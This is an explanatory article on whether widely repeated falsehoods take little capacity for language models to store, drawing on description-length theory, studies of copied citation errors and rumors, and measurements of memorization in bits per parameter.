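# Are popular misconceptions cheap for language models to encode?

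## What does it mean to say that a popular falsehood is cheap to encode?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, which contains many false statements. One optimistic view is that a network that summarizes this writing briefly should end up with an accurate picture of the world, because an accurate picture accounts for an enormous number of texts at once, while errors have to be stored one at a time. The rebuttal is that a shared error seems to take hardly any room to store when people repeat it in almost the same words, as they do with the saying that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

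Both the argument and the rebuttal rest on a technical idea of cost, measured in bits, and on a particular class of false answers.

### Misconceptions, imitative falsehoods and slips

A misconception is a false claim that many people hold or repeat. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of test questions that some people answer wrongly, introduced the related term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely. Its examples from OpenAI's GPT-3 include the answers that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis and that a smashed mirror means seven years of bad luck.

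Misconceptions are held by people, while imitative falsehoods appear in a model's output, and either can occur without the other. GPT-3 also recommended inviting a suspected vampire indoors and then staking them, an imitative falsehood that comes from fiction and that few people believe. Conversely, a misconception that millions of people hold may produce no imitative falsehood if most writing on the subject aims to correct it.

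A one-off mistake is different again. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812; the product is 152,643. No body of writing repeats the figure 14812, and GPT-3 produced it because it had learned multiplication badly. Lin and colleagues inferred that a closer fit to the training text should make such mistakes rarer and imitative falsehoods more common. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that a model would still make errors after ordinary training even if the training text contained none. The dispute about cheap falsehoods concerns only errors that are already in the text.

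### From prediction to bits

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower this penalty over the whole collection of training text. A base model has had this training and no further training to act as an assistant. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes its predictions as approximating the statistical patterns of its training text. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the text is true or false.

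This penalty is called surprisal, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that it gave 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. Suppose the words "seven years of bad luck" follow a sentence about a broken mirror, and each word is one token. A model trained on text that includes the saying might give "seven" a probability of 1/2 and each of the other four words 15/16. The surprisal is then 1 bit for "seven" and about 0.09 bits for each of the other words, or about 1.4 bits in total. A model that was never trained on the saying might give each word a probability of 1/1000, for a surprisal of about 10 bits per word and 50 bits for the phrase.

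These figures are also approximately the lengths of compressed computer files. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictive model into a lossless compressor, a program that shrinks a text and can restore it exactly. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the actual first token, divides that slice in the same way among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. Then it writes a short binary number that identifies the final slice. In the mirror example, the model that knows the saying ends with a slice about 0.39 wide, and the other model ends with one a million-billionth wide. A narrow slice takes many more binary digits to identify,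 and the number of digits is within a bit or two of the total surprisal. Lowering the prediction loss on a text is therefore the same task as shortening its lossless encoding, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states.

Entropy is the average surprisal of text from a source when the predictor knows the source's true probabilities. Text with low entropy is easy to predict. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have an average length shorter than the entropy. Real models only approximate the source, and their average code length, the cross-entropy, is at least as large as the entropy.

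### Description length

The receiver of a compressed text cannot decode it without the model that encoded it. Strictly, then, the parameters belong in the bill too, a point that *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) makes in passing and that the training loss leaves out. The full accounting comes from the minimum description length principle, a theory of statistical inference that Jorma Rissanen began in the 1970s. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest version: choose the hypothesis that minimizes the sum of two lengths. For a language model M and a collection of texts D, the sum is

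L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to record the texts with the model's help, that is, their total surprisal.

One of Grünwald's examples is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. We can shorten the table by stating the law of falling bodies once, listing the heights, and recording only the small differences between the measured times and the law's predictions. A very elaborate formula could reproduce every measurement exactly, including the errors, but the formula would be so long that it would cancel the saving. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the string itself.

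Applying this to a neural network requires choosing a code for describing the model. Grünwald warns that L(M) depends on this choice, since the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Delétang and colleagues chose a plain code that uses two bytes for each parameter. Under that code, a network of seven billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes whether or not it has learned the saying about mirrors. Developers fix the number of parameters before training starts, so training can change only L(D | M). The bits that a falsehood takes up in such a network are therefore a share of its limited capacity.

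Another way to count bits, called prequential coding, avoids describing the parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains it through a sender and a receiver who start with the same untrained network and the same training recipe. The sender encodes each batch with the current network, and both then train on that batch. The sender never transmits the model, but the total still includes the information needed to learn it, as the extra bits that early batches take compared with what the finished network would have needed. For the mirror saying, these extra bits are the excess surprisal on its first few appearances, when the phrase takes something like 50 bits instead of 1.4.

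Neither form of accounting proves that trained networks tend toward short descriptions. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether reasoning based on Occam's razor holds for networks with far more parameters than they need. Anyone who argues from description length to what a particular model contains, on either side, assumes that such reasoning holds at least roughly.

### The argument from one world

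The first half of the original argument is that very different texts depend on the same facts. Tide tables, accounts of eclipses and reports of space missions all reflect the Moon's position and motion, so a model that represents those facts once can use them to predict all three. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, defended a similar claim in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in 2023 as *Ilya Sutskever*. He argued that a model has to understand the reality that led someone to produce the next token in order to predict it well, because compressing the statistics of text requires that understanding.

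Random errors are false answers that differ from case to case and can't be predicted from the question. If one writer puts the Moon 200,000 kilometres away and another puts it at 900,000, the two errors share nothing that would help a model predict either one. Suppose a thousand texts each contain a wrong number, and each number is equally likely to be any of sixteen values. Recording them takes 4 bits each, or 4,000 bits in total, and as with Grünwald's coin tosses, a better model can't reduce that total. The true distance needs to be recorded only once, however many texts repeat it.

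In *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, Owain Evans compares a model's answer to a weighted majority vote of the relevant training documents, in which scattered wrong answers would tend to cancel out or lose. He treats this as a simplification, since models can also reason their way to answers that no document contains. He adds that methods of pooling human judgments usually fail when everyone has the same strong bias. A popular misconception seems to be an example of this.

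The first half also gives less support to truthfulness than it may seem to. The reality behind a piece of text includes its author. Sutskever said that people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a model could deduce them from the text. Some of those ideas are wrong, and a model that predicts people well has to represent them along with the facts. Grünwald considers it an advantage of the description-length principle that it does not require any "underlying truth". The principle selects whatever compresses the data. A true account of the world helps to compress text because it helps to predict what people write, and an account of people's mistakes can help in the same way.

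### The rebuttal

A critic can accept that many texts describe the same world and still deny that errors are always hard to encode.

1. Popular falsehoods recur in nearly the same words.
2. Many people share them, so the same falsehood appears in texts by writers who have no connection with one another.
3. Text that recurs in this way is easy to predict; its entropy is low.
4. Storing popular falsehoods therefore costs a model few bits, and a preference for short descriptions gives little reason to leave them out.

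Fixed wording keeps the stored item short, because one version covers most appearances. Wide sharing makes the item worth storing, because the model stores it once and saves bits each time the falsehood comes up again. A falsehood can have one of these properties without the other. Many people might hold a false belief about taxes but each put it differently, while a hoax message might circulate word for word among people who mostly don't believe it.

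A model can easily predict some sentences from general knowledge of the language and the world, so it does not need to store them individually. But nothing about glass suggests the number seven, and a model finds "seven years" predictable in the saying about broken mirrors only after it has stored the saying. The low surprisal is therefore a result of storage and cannot by itself explain why the saying takes little capacity to store. The saying takes little capacity because it is short and made of ordinary words.

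A model also has to store popular misconceptions separately, because knowing the superstition about mirrors does not help it predict the one about knuckles. By contrast, coherent errors are false answers that all follow from one consistent wrong rule, such as a mistaken rule of algebra that someone applies to every problem. A model can store such a rule once and derive any number of false answers from it. The rebuttal is most plausible if it means that the list of popular misconceptions is short compared with the amount of text in which they appear.

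### Three meanings of "cheap"

Calling a popular falsehood "cheap" to encode can mean that it takes few bits to store, that it takes few bits to encode each time it occurs, or that it competes equally with the truth. The premises above mainly concern the first claim, and the other two do not follow from it.

A formula from Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, helps to keep them apart. Krestnikov considers a set of problems, each of which appears with an answer from a correct system T₁ and an answer from an alternative system T₂. An ideal learner that had to record all of it would need

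L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(z) + L(answers | T, z)

bits, where z is the list of which system each answer came from. Krestnikov offers this as a picture of an idealized learner and does not present it as a theorem about how real networks train. Its use here is that storing the falsehood appears in only one of the four terms, L(T₂).

The number of bits needed at each occurrence depends heavily on z. Suppose that one in ten documents that mention a broken mirror goes on to repeat the superstition, that the rest say something true, and that nothing earlier in a document shows which kind it is. A model then does best by giving the superstition a probability of 1/10. Each occurrence of the superstition takes 3.3 bits, however compactly the model has stored the wording, and each true continuation takes 0.15 bits. Over a million such documents, the uncertainty alone adds about 470,000 bits. If the opening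 lines do show whether the document is a collection of folklore or a page of corrections, nearly all of those bits are saved. So a falsehood takes few bits at each occurrence when the text before it makes it predictable.

The formula has no term for whether a falsehood competes evenly with the truth. The ideal learner stores both systems and keeps track of which one is in use, so it does not have to choose between them. The two compete when someone asks a plain question and the model has to divide its probability between a false answer and a true one. On Krestnikov's reasoning, the answers come out about equal if they take about the same number of bits to describe and appear equally often. A falsehood can take few bits to store without meeting either condition. In the example above, true continuations outnumber the superstition by nine to one, and a model that reproduced those proportions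 would favour the truth by the same margin. The true answer may also need little storage if it follows from other things the model already represents, such as what glass is.

Wording can instead favor the false answer. Writers can deny the mirror superstition in dozens of ways, such as by saying that nothing happens, that it is only a superstition, or that you should watch out for the splinters. The probability of a true answer is spread over all those phrasings, while the probability of the false answer is concentrated in one. The most likely single sentence can therefore be false even when true answers are more probable in total.

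## Do popular misconceptions really circulate in fixed wording?

The rebuttal's first premise is that popular falsehoods recur in nearly the same words. The superstition about breaking mirrors fits this premise, because English speakers nearly always describe the penalty as "seven years of bad luck". Many other misconceptions have no standard sentence. Someone who thinks sugar makes children hyperactive might complain that the kids are bouncing off the walls after the birthday cake, or might refuse them sweets at bedtime because they'll never sleep, and those two remarks share almost no words. Because the premise is about human writing, researchers can test it by comparing texts, and they have compared chain messages, quotations, political rumors and lists of references.

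Three processes could fix the wording of a falsehood. People may copy it from an earlier text. They may shorten it each time they retell it from memory, until it is short enough to repeat exactly. Or many versions may circulate, and the ones that are easy to remember may replace the rest. Each process should leave different traces. Copying preserves everything in the original, including its length and typing errors, while shortening should leave something brief. The third process requires a period with many versions, followed by one with few.

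### Copied mistakes in lists of references

The clearest evidence of direct copying concerns errors that nobody believes in. Scientific papers identify the works they cite by volume, page and year, and authors sometimes get a digit wrong. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) examined such misprints in citations of twelve well-known physics papers. By late 2002 one of these papers had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. Those 196 included only 45 different misprints, and the most common, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times. Coincidence can't explain this, because a reference can go wrong in about 10,000 ways (Simkin and Roychowdhury, *Read before you cite!*).

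The repeats allow an estimate of how common copying is. At least 151 of the 196 misprinted citations (196 minus 45) repeated a mistake that was already in print. If the authors of the other 45 all took the reference from the original paper, then 45 out of 196, or 23%, did so. A fuller model, in which people who copy can also introduce new misprints, gives the share R of citations that come from the original as

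R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

where N is the number of citations, T the number with a misprint and D the number of different misprints. For this paper R is 22%, and for the twelve papers it ranges from 11% to 58%. After further corrections, Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that scientists copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. They also inferred that most of these scientists had not read the work they cited. Critics objected that a person can read a paper and still copy the reference from somewhere else, but that dispute doesn't affect the estimate of copying.

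The same figures show a limit to what copying can explain. More than 95% of the 4,301 citations were correct, and the most popular misprint made up less than 2% of the total. The correct reference is as fixed as any misprint, so copying preserved it too, and it was far more common from the start. Reference lists are also an extreme case of fixed wording, because page numbers can't be paraphrased.

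Quotations are closer to ordinary misconceptions. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes how Hoerman and Nowicke checked a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset that Cole and Cole had quoted. Hoerman and Nowicke found that six of the seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage had copied it second-hand. A writer who copies a quotation second-hand also copies any mistake in it, which is presumably how many misquotations spread. The paper also reports that Broadus found that 23% of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book.

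### Shortening in retelling

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, studied what happens when people have no text to copy. In his method of serial reproduction, one person reads a story and writes it down from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story unfamiliar to his participants. They changed the order of events, added causal connections that seemed missing and left out whatever did not fit their expectations, according to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* (2026). Bartlett thought that a story goes through many such changes before it reaches a relatively fixed form and spreads through a whole community.

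His experiments show more of the changes than of the fixed form. Even participants who followed cricket keenly introduced almost every possible error as they passed a report of a match down the chain.

The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman did observe stories becoming stable as they were retold. Their paper "The Basic Psychology of Rumor", which Schramm reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), describes experiments with more than forty groups, including students, soldiers and police officials. Someone described about twenty details of a picture to a person who couldn't see it, while an audience watched the picture on a screen. That person passed the description on to the next, and so on through six or seven people in all.

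In the eleven experiments behind Allport and Postman's main curve, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. The loss then slowed, and the last two reports in a chain were more alike than any earlier pair. Allport and Postman reasoned that a short statement leaves little to get wrong and takes almost no effort to memorize. One of their examples of a rumor this short was "The CIO is communist controlled", about an American federation of labor unions. They also thought their method exaggerated the role of rote memory, because they had asked people to be accurate and left almost no time between hearing and telling. In ordinary life, people who spread rumors have other aims and may retell the story days later.

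When a chain settles on a short sentence, the wording is fixed only for that chain. Forty chains could start from the same picture and end with forty different sentences, each of them stable. A whole population will use the same words only if one version spreads widely, and shortening alone cannot make that happen.

Separate groups sometimes arrived at the same false content. One of the pictures showed a white man holding a razor while he argued with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with that picture, the Black man was holding the razor in the final report. Allport and Postman attributed the change to a racial stereotype and noted that even people without hostile feelings might make it. The groups had no common text to copy, and they agreed because they shared an expectation.

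Cultural information tends to become more compressible as people learn it and pass it on, according to *Culture* (Tamariz and Kirby, 2015). In experiments on this, each person usually both learns the material and reproduces it, so either step might cause the change. Tamariz and Kirby found that learning seemed to be the cause, while reproduction added random changes that later people inherited. If this holds for text on the web, people simplify claims they have to remember but have little reason to simplify claims they can paste.

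### What happens to messages that people paste

*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) analyzed more than 460 million Facebook posts from April 2009 to October 2011. Facebook did not yet have a button for sharing a text post, so people copied a friend's message and pasted it into their own status box, where they could edit it before posting. The researchers grouped similar messages into 4,087 "memes", their word for a message and all its altered versions.

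One meme began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it as their status for the rest of the day. People posted that exact version over 470,000 times. Another version, which appeared 60,000 times, added "thinks that" at the start so the sentence would follow the user's name. Of all copies of this meme, 89% were exact.

Changes in one copy out of nine add up over successive copies. If the rate stays the same at every step, a message has about a 56% chance (0.89 to the fifth power) of coming through five copies unchanged, and about a 31% chance of coming through ten. Adamic and colleagues found that versions usually drifted further from the original as the chain of copies grew longer.

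The changes tended to fall at the beginning and end of a meme. A sequence of four words from the middle of a meme's most popular version appeared, on average, in 70.2% of the other versions, compared with 59.3% for the first four words and 50.3% for the last four. Someone who selects text with a mouse can easily miss the beginning or the end, and many people add their own remarks there. Each version counts once in these percentages, however many people posted it, so they understate how much of the total text was identical.

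A similar message promised money to anyone who passed it on, because the month had five Saturdays, five Sundays and five Mondays, which supposedly happens once every 823 years. Such runs of three weekdays actually occur about once a year. People updated the month and the weekdays as time passed, and only "823 years" stayed the same. In *Rumor Cascades*, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014) found that copy-and-paste rumors like this one change over time and that different versions tend to dominate different bursts of popularity.

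Newspapers and blogs show copying on a similar scale. Jure Leskovec and colleagues built a system to follow frequently repeated quotes and phrases across online news. The project's page, Stanford SNAP's *About MemeTracker*, reports more than 17 million different phrases, with about 54% of the mentions in blogs and 46% in news media. The project also charted how quotations changed as they spread, even though writers are supposed to reproduce them exactly.

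Both projects looked for text that people repeat. Adamic and colleagues found their memes by searching for instructions such as "copy and paste" or "repost", and Leskovec's team tracked the most frequent phrases. A belief that everyone expresses differently would hardly show up in either collection. The results show that people can preserve a sentence through hundreds of thousands of copies, but they can't show how many misconceptions circulate in fixed wording.

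### Do memorable versions win?

Selection is harder to observe than copying, because versions that die out usually leave no record. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* (2025) reviews research on why some folktales survive, and reports that people remember and pass on stories that suit their cognitive biases, such as an interest in social information. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* starts from the related hypothesis that the better a story matches people's expectations, the more stably they recall it.

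A story that has survived this kind of selection still changes when people retell it. Memorability seems to preserve its plot better than its wording. In one experiment, chains of five people retold the urban legend of the vanishing hitchhiker, a ghost who accepts a lift home and disappears from the car. Participants reproduced slightly more of its details than of "The War of the Ghosts", about 24% compared with 21%, but the two stories deteriorated at a similar rate.

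The Facebook data also weaken an inference that is tempting to make, namely that a dominant wording must have won because it was catchy. Adamic and colleagues compared their memes with a mathematical model called the Yule process. In the model, every existing post is equally likely to produce the next copy, and each copy has the same small chance of introducing a change. No version is better than any other. As the chance of change approaches zero, the share of versions that have exactly y copies approaches

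1 / (y(y + 1))

so half of all versions appear once, a sixth appear twice, and a very few appear an enormous number of times. The largest memes followed this pattern closely. An early start is enough to make one wording dominant.

There was also some selection among versions, though it was mostly weak. Slightly shorter versions were a little more popular, and versions with spelling errors were slightly less popular. Phrases asking people to copy the meme helped most. Versions containing "please post this as" were on average 2.6 times as common as versions of the same meme without those exact words. The most popular versions were just as likely as the others to be altered when copied, and Adamic and colleagues concluded that a meme does not converge on one best wording.

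### Rumors that come back changed

Evidence from political rumors is mixed. *Political Rumoring on Twitter During the 2012 US Presidential Election*, by Shin, Jian and colleagues, analyzed 330,538 Twitter messages and found that rumors about the candidates spread mainly through the retweet button, which republishes a message unchanged. Other users rarely contested the rumors.

A later study by Shin and colleagues (2018) followed 17 rumors from that election for over 13 months. Most of the false rumors came back periodically and the true ones did not, according to a summary of the study, paranjoy.in's *The diffusion of misinformation on social media* (2019). The returning rumors often had new material attached, such as a then-popular hashtag, and their storylines tended to become more exaggerated and aggressive. The researchers measured the changes with cosine similarity, which compares how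 often each word occurs in two texts. It equals 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. A low score can mean that people reworded the claim or that they added new sentences around an old one.

These findings are compatible if a rumor's wording stays stable during a burst of attention and changes between bursts. Copying text with a button or by pasting takes seconds and keeps it intact. When a rumor returns months later, someone has to write it up again and fit it to a new audience and new events. The Facebook messages about the calendar followed much the same pattern. A collection of web text that covers many years would then contain several clusters of near-duplicates for one rumor.

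Some rewording may help a falsehood spread. Yan, Lin and Chung (2022), in *Are Mutated Misinformation More Contagious?*, studied how Twitter users altered COVID-19 information when commenting on news articles. More alteration was associated with wider spread, especially for articles from non-credible outlets. This counts against the idea that selection favors unchanged wording, though the direction of cause is uncertain, since an article that spreads widely also reaches more people who might reword it.

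People who adapt a meme to their audience can reverse its message. The Facebook post about health care began among liberals, but Adamic and colleagues found conservative versions, including one in which no one should die "because Obamacare rations their healthcare", and joke versions about beer and zombies. The sentence pattern was the most stable part of the meme.

People introduce more novelty than ChatGPT when they retell a story (*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, 2024). If chatbots write a growing share of the web, the falsehoods they repeat might become more uniformly worded than those people pass on, though a study of story retelling is only weak evidence for that.

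### Fixed phrases, loose claims and theories

Popular misconceptions differ in what stays the same from one text to the next, and three broad kinds need separate treatment.

Some misconceptions are fixed phrases. No character in the film *Casablanca* says "Play it again, Sam", and people repeat the same four words because the mistake is in the wording itself. Numerical factoids are similar. The claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains can be worded in various ways, but the figure rarely changes. These cases fit the premise about fixed wording well, and they resemble the material in the studies of copying, where a wrong page number and "823 years" survived because nobody had a reason to alter them.

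Other misconceptions are short claims that people state in many ways, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive. Texts that draw on such a claim link the same topic to the same conclusion. A parent who says "no cake after six" relies on the belief without stating it, and a search for any particular phrase would miss the remark. The premise of fixed wording fits these misconceptions poorly. The claim may still be simple enough for a model to store with little capacity, but that argument would have to start from the simplicity of the idea, because the wording varies.

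The wording of explanatory theories varies even more. Many people think that summer is warm because the Earth is then closer to the Sun. Someone who reasons from this theory can give wrong answers to new questions, such as that Australia must have summer in July. These errors are coherent because they follow from the same theory. But two people who share the theory may never write the same sentence, so the premise that misconceptions circulate in fixed wording doesn't apply to what they write.

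One belief can appear in all of these forms. The brain misconception is a numerical factoid when someone gives the figure, a loose claim when an advertiser promises to unlock hidden potential, and close to a theory when a writer uses it to explain how telepathy could work. Classifying the statements in a body of text is therefore safer than classifying the belief behind them.

No study described here began with a list of misconceptions and measured how many have a standard wording. A researcher could do this with the false answers in TruthfulQA, by collecting web sentences that assert each one and counting how many different wordings account for half of those sentences. Without such a count, it's easy to overestimate the share of misconceptions that have a fixed wording, because they come to mind first and are the easiest to search for.

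### Corrections repeat the claim

How often a phrase appears is also a poor measure of how many people believe it. To deny a claim, a writer usually has to state it first, and a well-known falsehood attracts many denials. The headline "No, you don't use only 10 percent of your brain" contains nearly the whole factoid, as do quiz books, dictionaries of misconceptions and scientific papers about why the belief persists.

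Jokes can outnumber serious corrections. In 2011, people posted a false rumor that Facebook was about to charge its users about 12.7 million times. The three most popular parodies were together posted over 8.6 million times, while plain warnings about the hoax were posted only about 5,000 times. One widely copied parody kept the rumor's words "Facebook will start charging" and then told readers to dance the Macarena naked on the dining table. Parodies made up about 40% of the combined posts of the rumor and its three leading spoofs, and presumably almost nobody who posted one believed it. Friggeri and colleagues also found that large rumors could keep spreading after receiving hundreds of comments linking to Snopes, a fact-checking site.

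Corrections and parodies help keep a phrase in circulation, and training on them exposes a model to the same words again. But they also surround the phrase with signs that the claim is false, such as "contrary to popular belief" or an absurd instruction. Counting the phrase without considering the surrounding text therefore counts fact-checkers and comedians as believers. It also misses believers who never write the claim down, such as a parent who just puts the cake away.

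## How many bits does a repeated falsehood cost?

"We only use ten percent of our brains" is convenient for counting bits because it is short and people rarely change the percentage when they repeat it. The bit counts below are invented round numbers, meant to show what the total depends on. Nobody has measured the actual counts in a real model.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model has stored nothing about the saying but can partly predict some of the words from the patterns of English, so that the sentence has a surprisal of 30 bits each time it occurs. Suppose also that the model could store an entry for the saying in 100 bits, which would reduce the surprisal to 3 bits. The remaining 3 bits come from small uncertainties, such as whether the writer will put "ten percent" or "10%".

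The entry takes more bits than the sentence itself because it also has to include a way to recognize contexts where the saying is likely to come up. Without that, the stored words wouldn't help the model predict anything.

Each occurrence then saves 27 bits. Since 100/27 is about 3.7, storage pays from the fourth occurrence. In general, an entry of E bits that lowers the surprisal from a to b is worth storing when the number of occurrences, n, satisfies

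n > E / (a − b)

| Occurrences | Total bits without an entry | Total bits with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 103 |
| 3 | 90 | 109 |
| 4 | 120 | 112 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 30,100 |

At 10,000 occurrences, the entry accounts for 0.3% of the remaining bits. Nearly all the rest comes from the 3 bits at each occurrence, so halving the entry's length would save 50 bits, while making each occurrence one bit easier to predict would save 10,000.

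Now suppose that 10,000 writers each make a different mistake, each with a surprisal of 30 bits. Recording all the mistakes takes 300,000 bits without entries and 1,030,000 bits with them. Storing one-off errors wouldn't reduce the total even if the entries were shorter, because an entry used only once saves at most 30 bits, and storing 30 bits of unpredictable information takes at least 30 bits on average.

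This contrast holds even if the inputs change a good deal. If the entry took 1,000 bits, storing it would save bits overall from the 38th occurrence. If people worded the claim so loosely that the entry lowered the surprisal only to 20 bits, storing it would save bits overall from the 11th. But 10,000 occurrences would then take 200,100 bits, compared with 30,100 for the fixed saying. Fixed wording therefore greatly increases how much a model saves by storing a popular misconception, but hardly affects whether storing it is worthwhile.

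### How much of a network the entries would fill

If a model stores 10,000 misconceptions at 100 bits each, they take up one million bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the misconceptions would take up about 278,000 parameters, or 0.0035% of an 8-billion-parameter model.

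This estimate comes from networks trained on sequences that had no patterns. Each sequence had 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Grammar and general knowledge don't help predict random tokens, so if a trained network can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored the difference.

Morris and colleagues trained each network on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The number of stored bits grew with the set until it reached a ceiling, which they took as the network's capacity. One network with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 sequences. Across networks of different sizes, the ceiling rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Storing each parameter in 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to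 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, may not find the parameter values that store the most bits.

Other researchers have obtained lower figures, partly because they counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, an employer and a few other attributes. Each person accounts for about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. The researchers counted only the names and attributes, and not surrounding text such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", although a network needs some capacity to predict that too. Their networks could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit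 when it appeared 100 times.

In one version of the data, every person had a single fixed biography, and in another, a language model wrote 40 different biographies of each person. The capacity was about 2 bits per parameter in both. So a model doesn't seem to need a separate entry for each wording of a claim, which makes the rebuttal more plausible for loosely worded beliefs, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive.

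Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues and got only about 0.785 bits per parameter. Each of their examples had four random tokens and a random label with 115 possible values. A network could therefore store at most about 7 bits per example, but it also had to tell the examples apart to give the right label. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, a network could store up to 704 bits per sequence, so recognizing a sequence from its start probably took a smaller share of its capacity.

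The networks and the training also differed. Song and Ye measured capacity in networks with only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. They used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero. Both can make exact memorization harder. Song and Ye didn't try to explain the gap between the two estimates, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

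Two other recent measurements fall within the same range. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained networks on random sequences of 100 binary digits, the same size as the imaginary entry for the ten-percent saying, and showed some sequences far more often than others. The networks stored 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, so each sequence took up 100 to 200 parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts of the form "Paris is the capital of France". They searched thoroughly for good training settings, showed each fact up to 40,000 times and required perfect recall. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, counting every parameter, for sets of at least 1,560 facts.

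| Study | What the networks stored | Bits per parameter | Share of an 8-billion-parameter model needed for one million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | about 3.6 | 0.0035% |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04–2.19 | 0.006% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 appearances | about 2 | 0.006% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 appearances | about 1 | 0.013% |
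| Song and Ye | Random labels | about 0.785 | 0.016% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | 0.5–1 | 0.013–0.025% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about seven, but even under the lowest, the list of misconceptions takes up only one four-thousandth of the model's capacity. All the estimates come from artificial data, and most come from small networks, so the exact shares for a large model trained on web text are uncertain. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds before 10,000 short falsehoods took up a noticeable share.

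### Why common patterns come first

A falsehood that needs only a small share of a model's capacity may still not be stored if that capacity is better used for many other things. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 0.002 bits of capacity per training token, so the model can't store most of the details.

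In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the two-part description length to work out what the best model should store as its permitted size grows. A very small model does best by storing patterns of grammar, because these help to predict almost every sentence. A larger one can add widely repeated facts, and a still larger one can add rarer facts. The second part of the code records anything that doesn't fit, as surprisal. Pan and colleagues treat the different ways of phrasing one fact as randomness, which a model should store last or not at all.

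For facts alone, they write the problem as choosing amounts of capacity m₁, m₂, … that minimize

Σ pᵢ Dᵢ(mᵢ), subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ C

where pᵢ is how often fact i comes up, mᵢ is the number of bits of capacity it receives, Dᵢ(mᵢ) is the avoidable surprisal that remains each time it comes up, and C is the total capacity. An extra bit for fact i lowers the sum by pᵢ times the resulting drop in Dᵢ. Other things being equal, the most frequent facts therefore receive capacity first, and facts below some frequency receive almost none.

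This raises the break-even point in the ten-percent example. An entry that the model uses 10,000 times saves 2,700 bits of surprisal per bit of storage, while one that it uses five times saves 1.35. Both are worth storing if the model has spare capacity, but a full model should leave out the rarer one. The threshold of four occurrences applies only to a coder that can lengthen its model whenever that shortens the total.

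Pan and colleagues found such a cutoff in experiments with invented biographies, some of which appeared much more often than others. A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how long they trained it. Larger networks learned rarer facts. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained networks on real web pages and tested them with PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects.

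Whether a network learns a repeated item depends on how frequent the item is relative to the rest of the text, not just on how many times it occurs. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare allocating a network's capacity to packing a knapsack. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained a network with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, the network recalled almost none of the facts, even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Recall climbed steadily only once the share passed 30%. Larger networks needed a smaller share.

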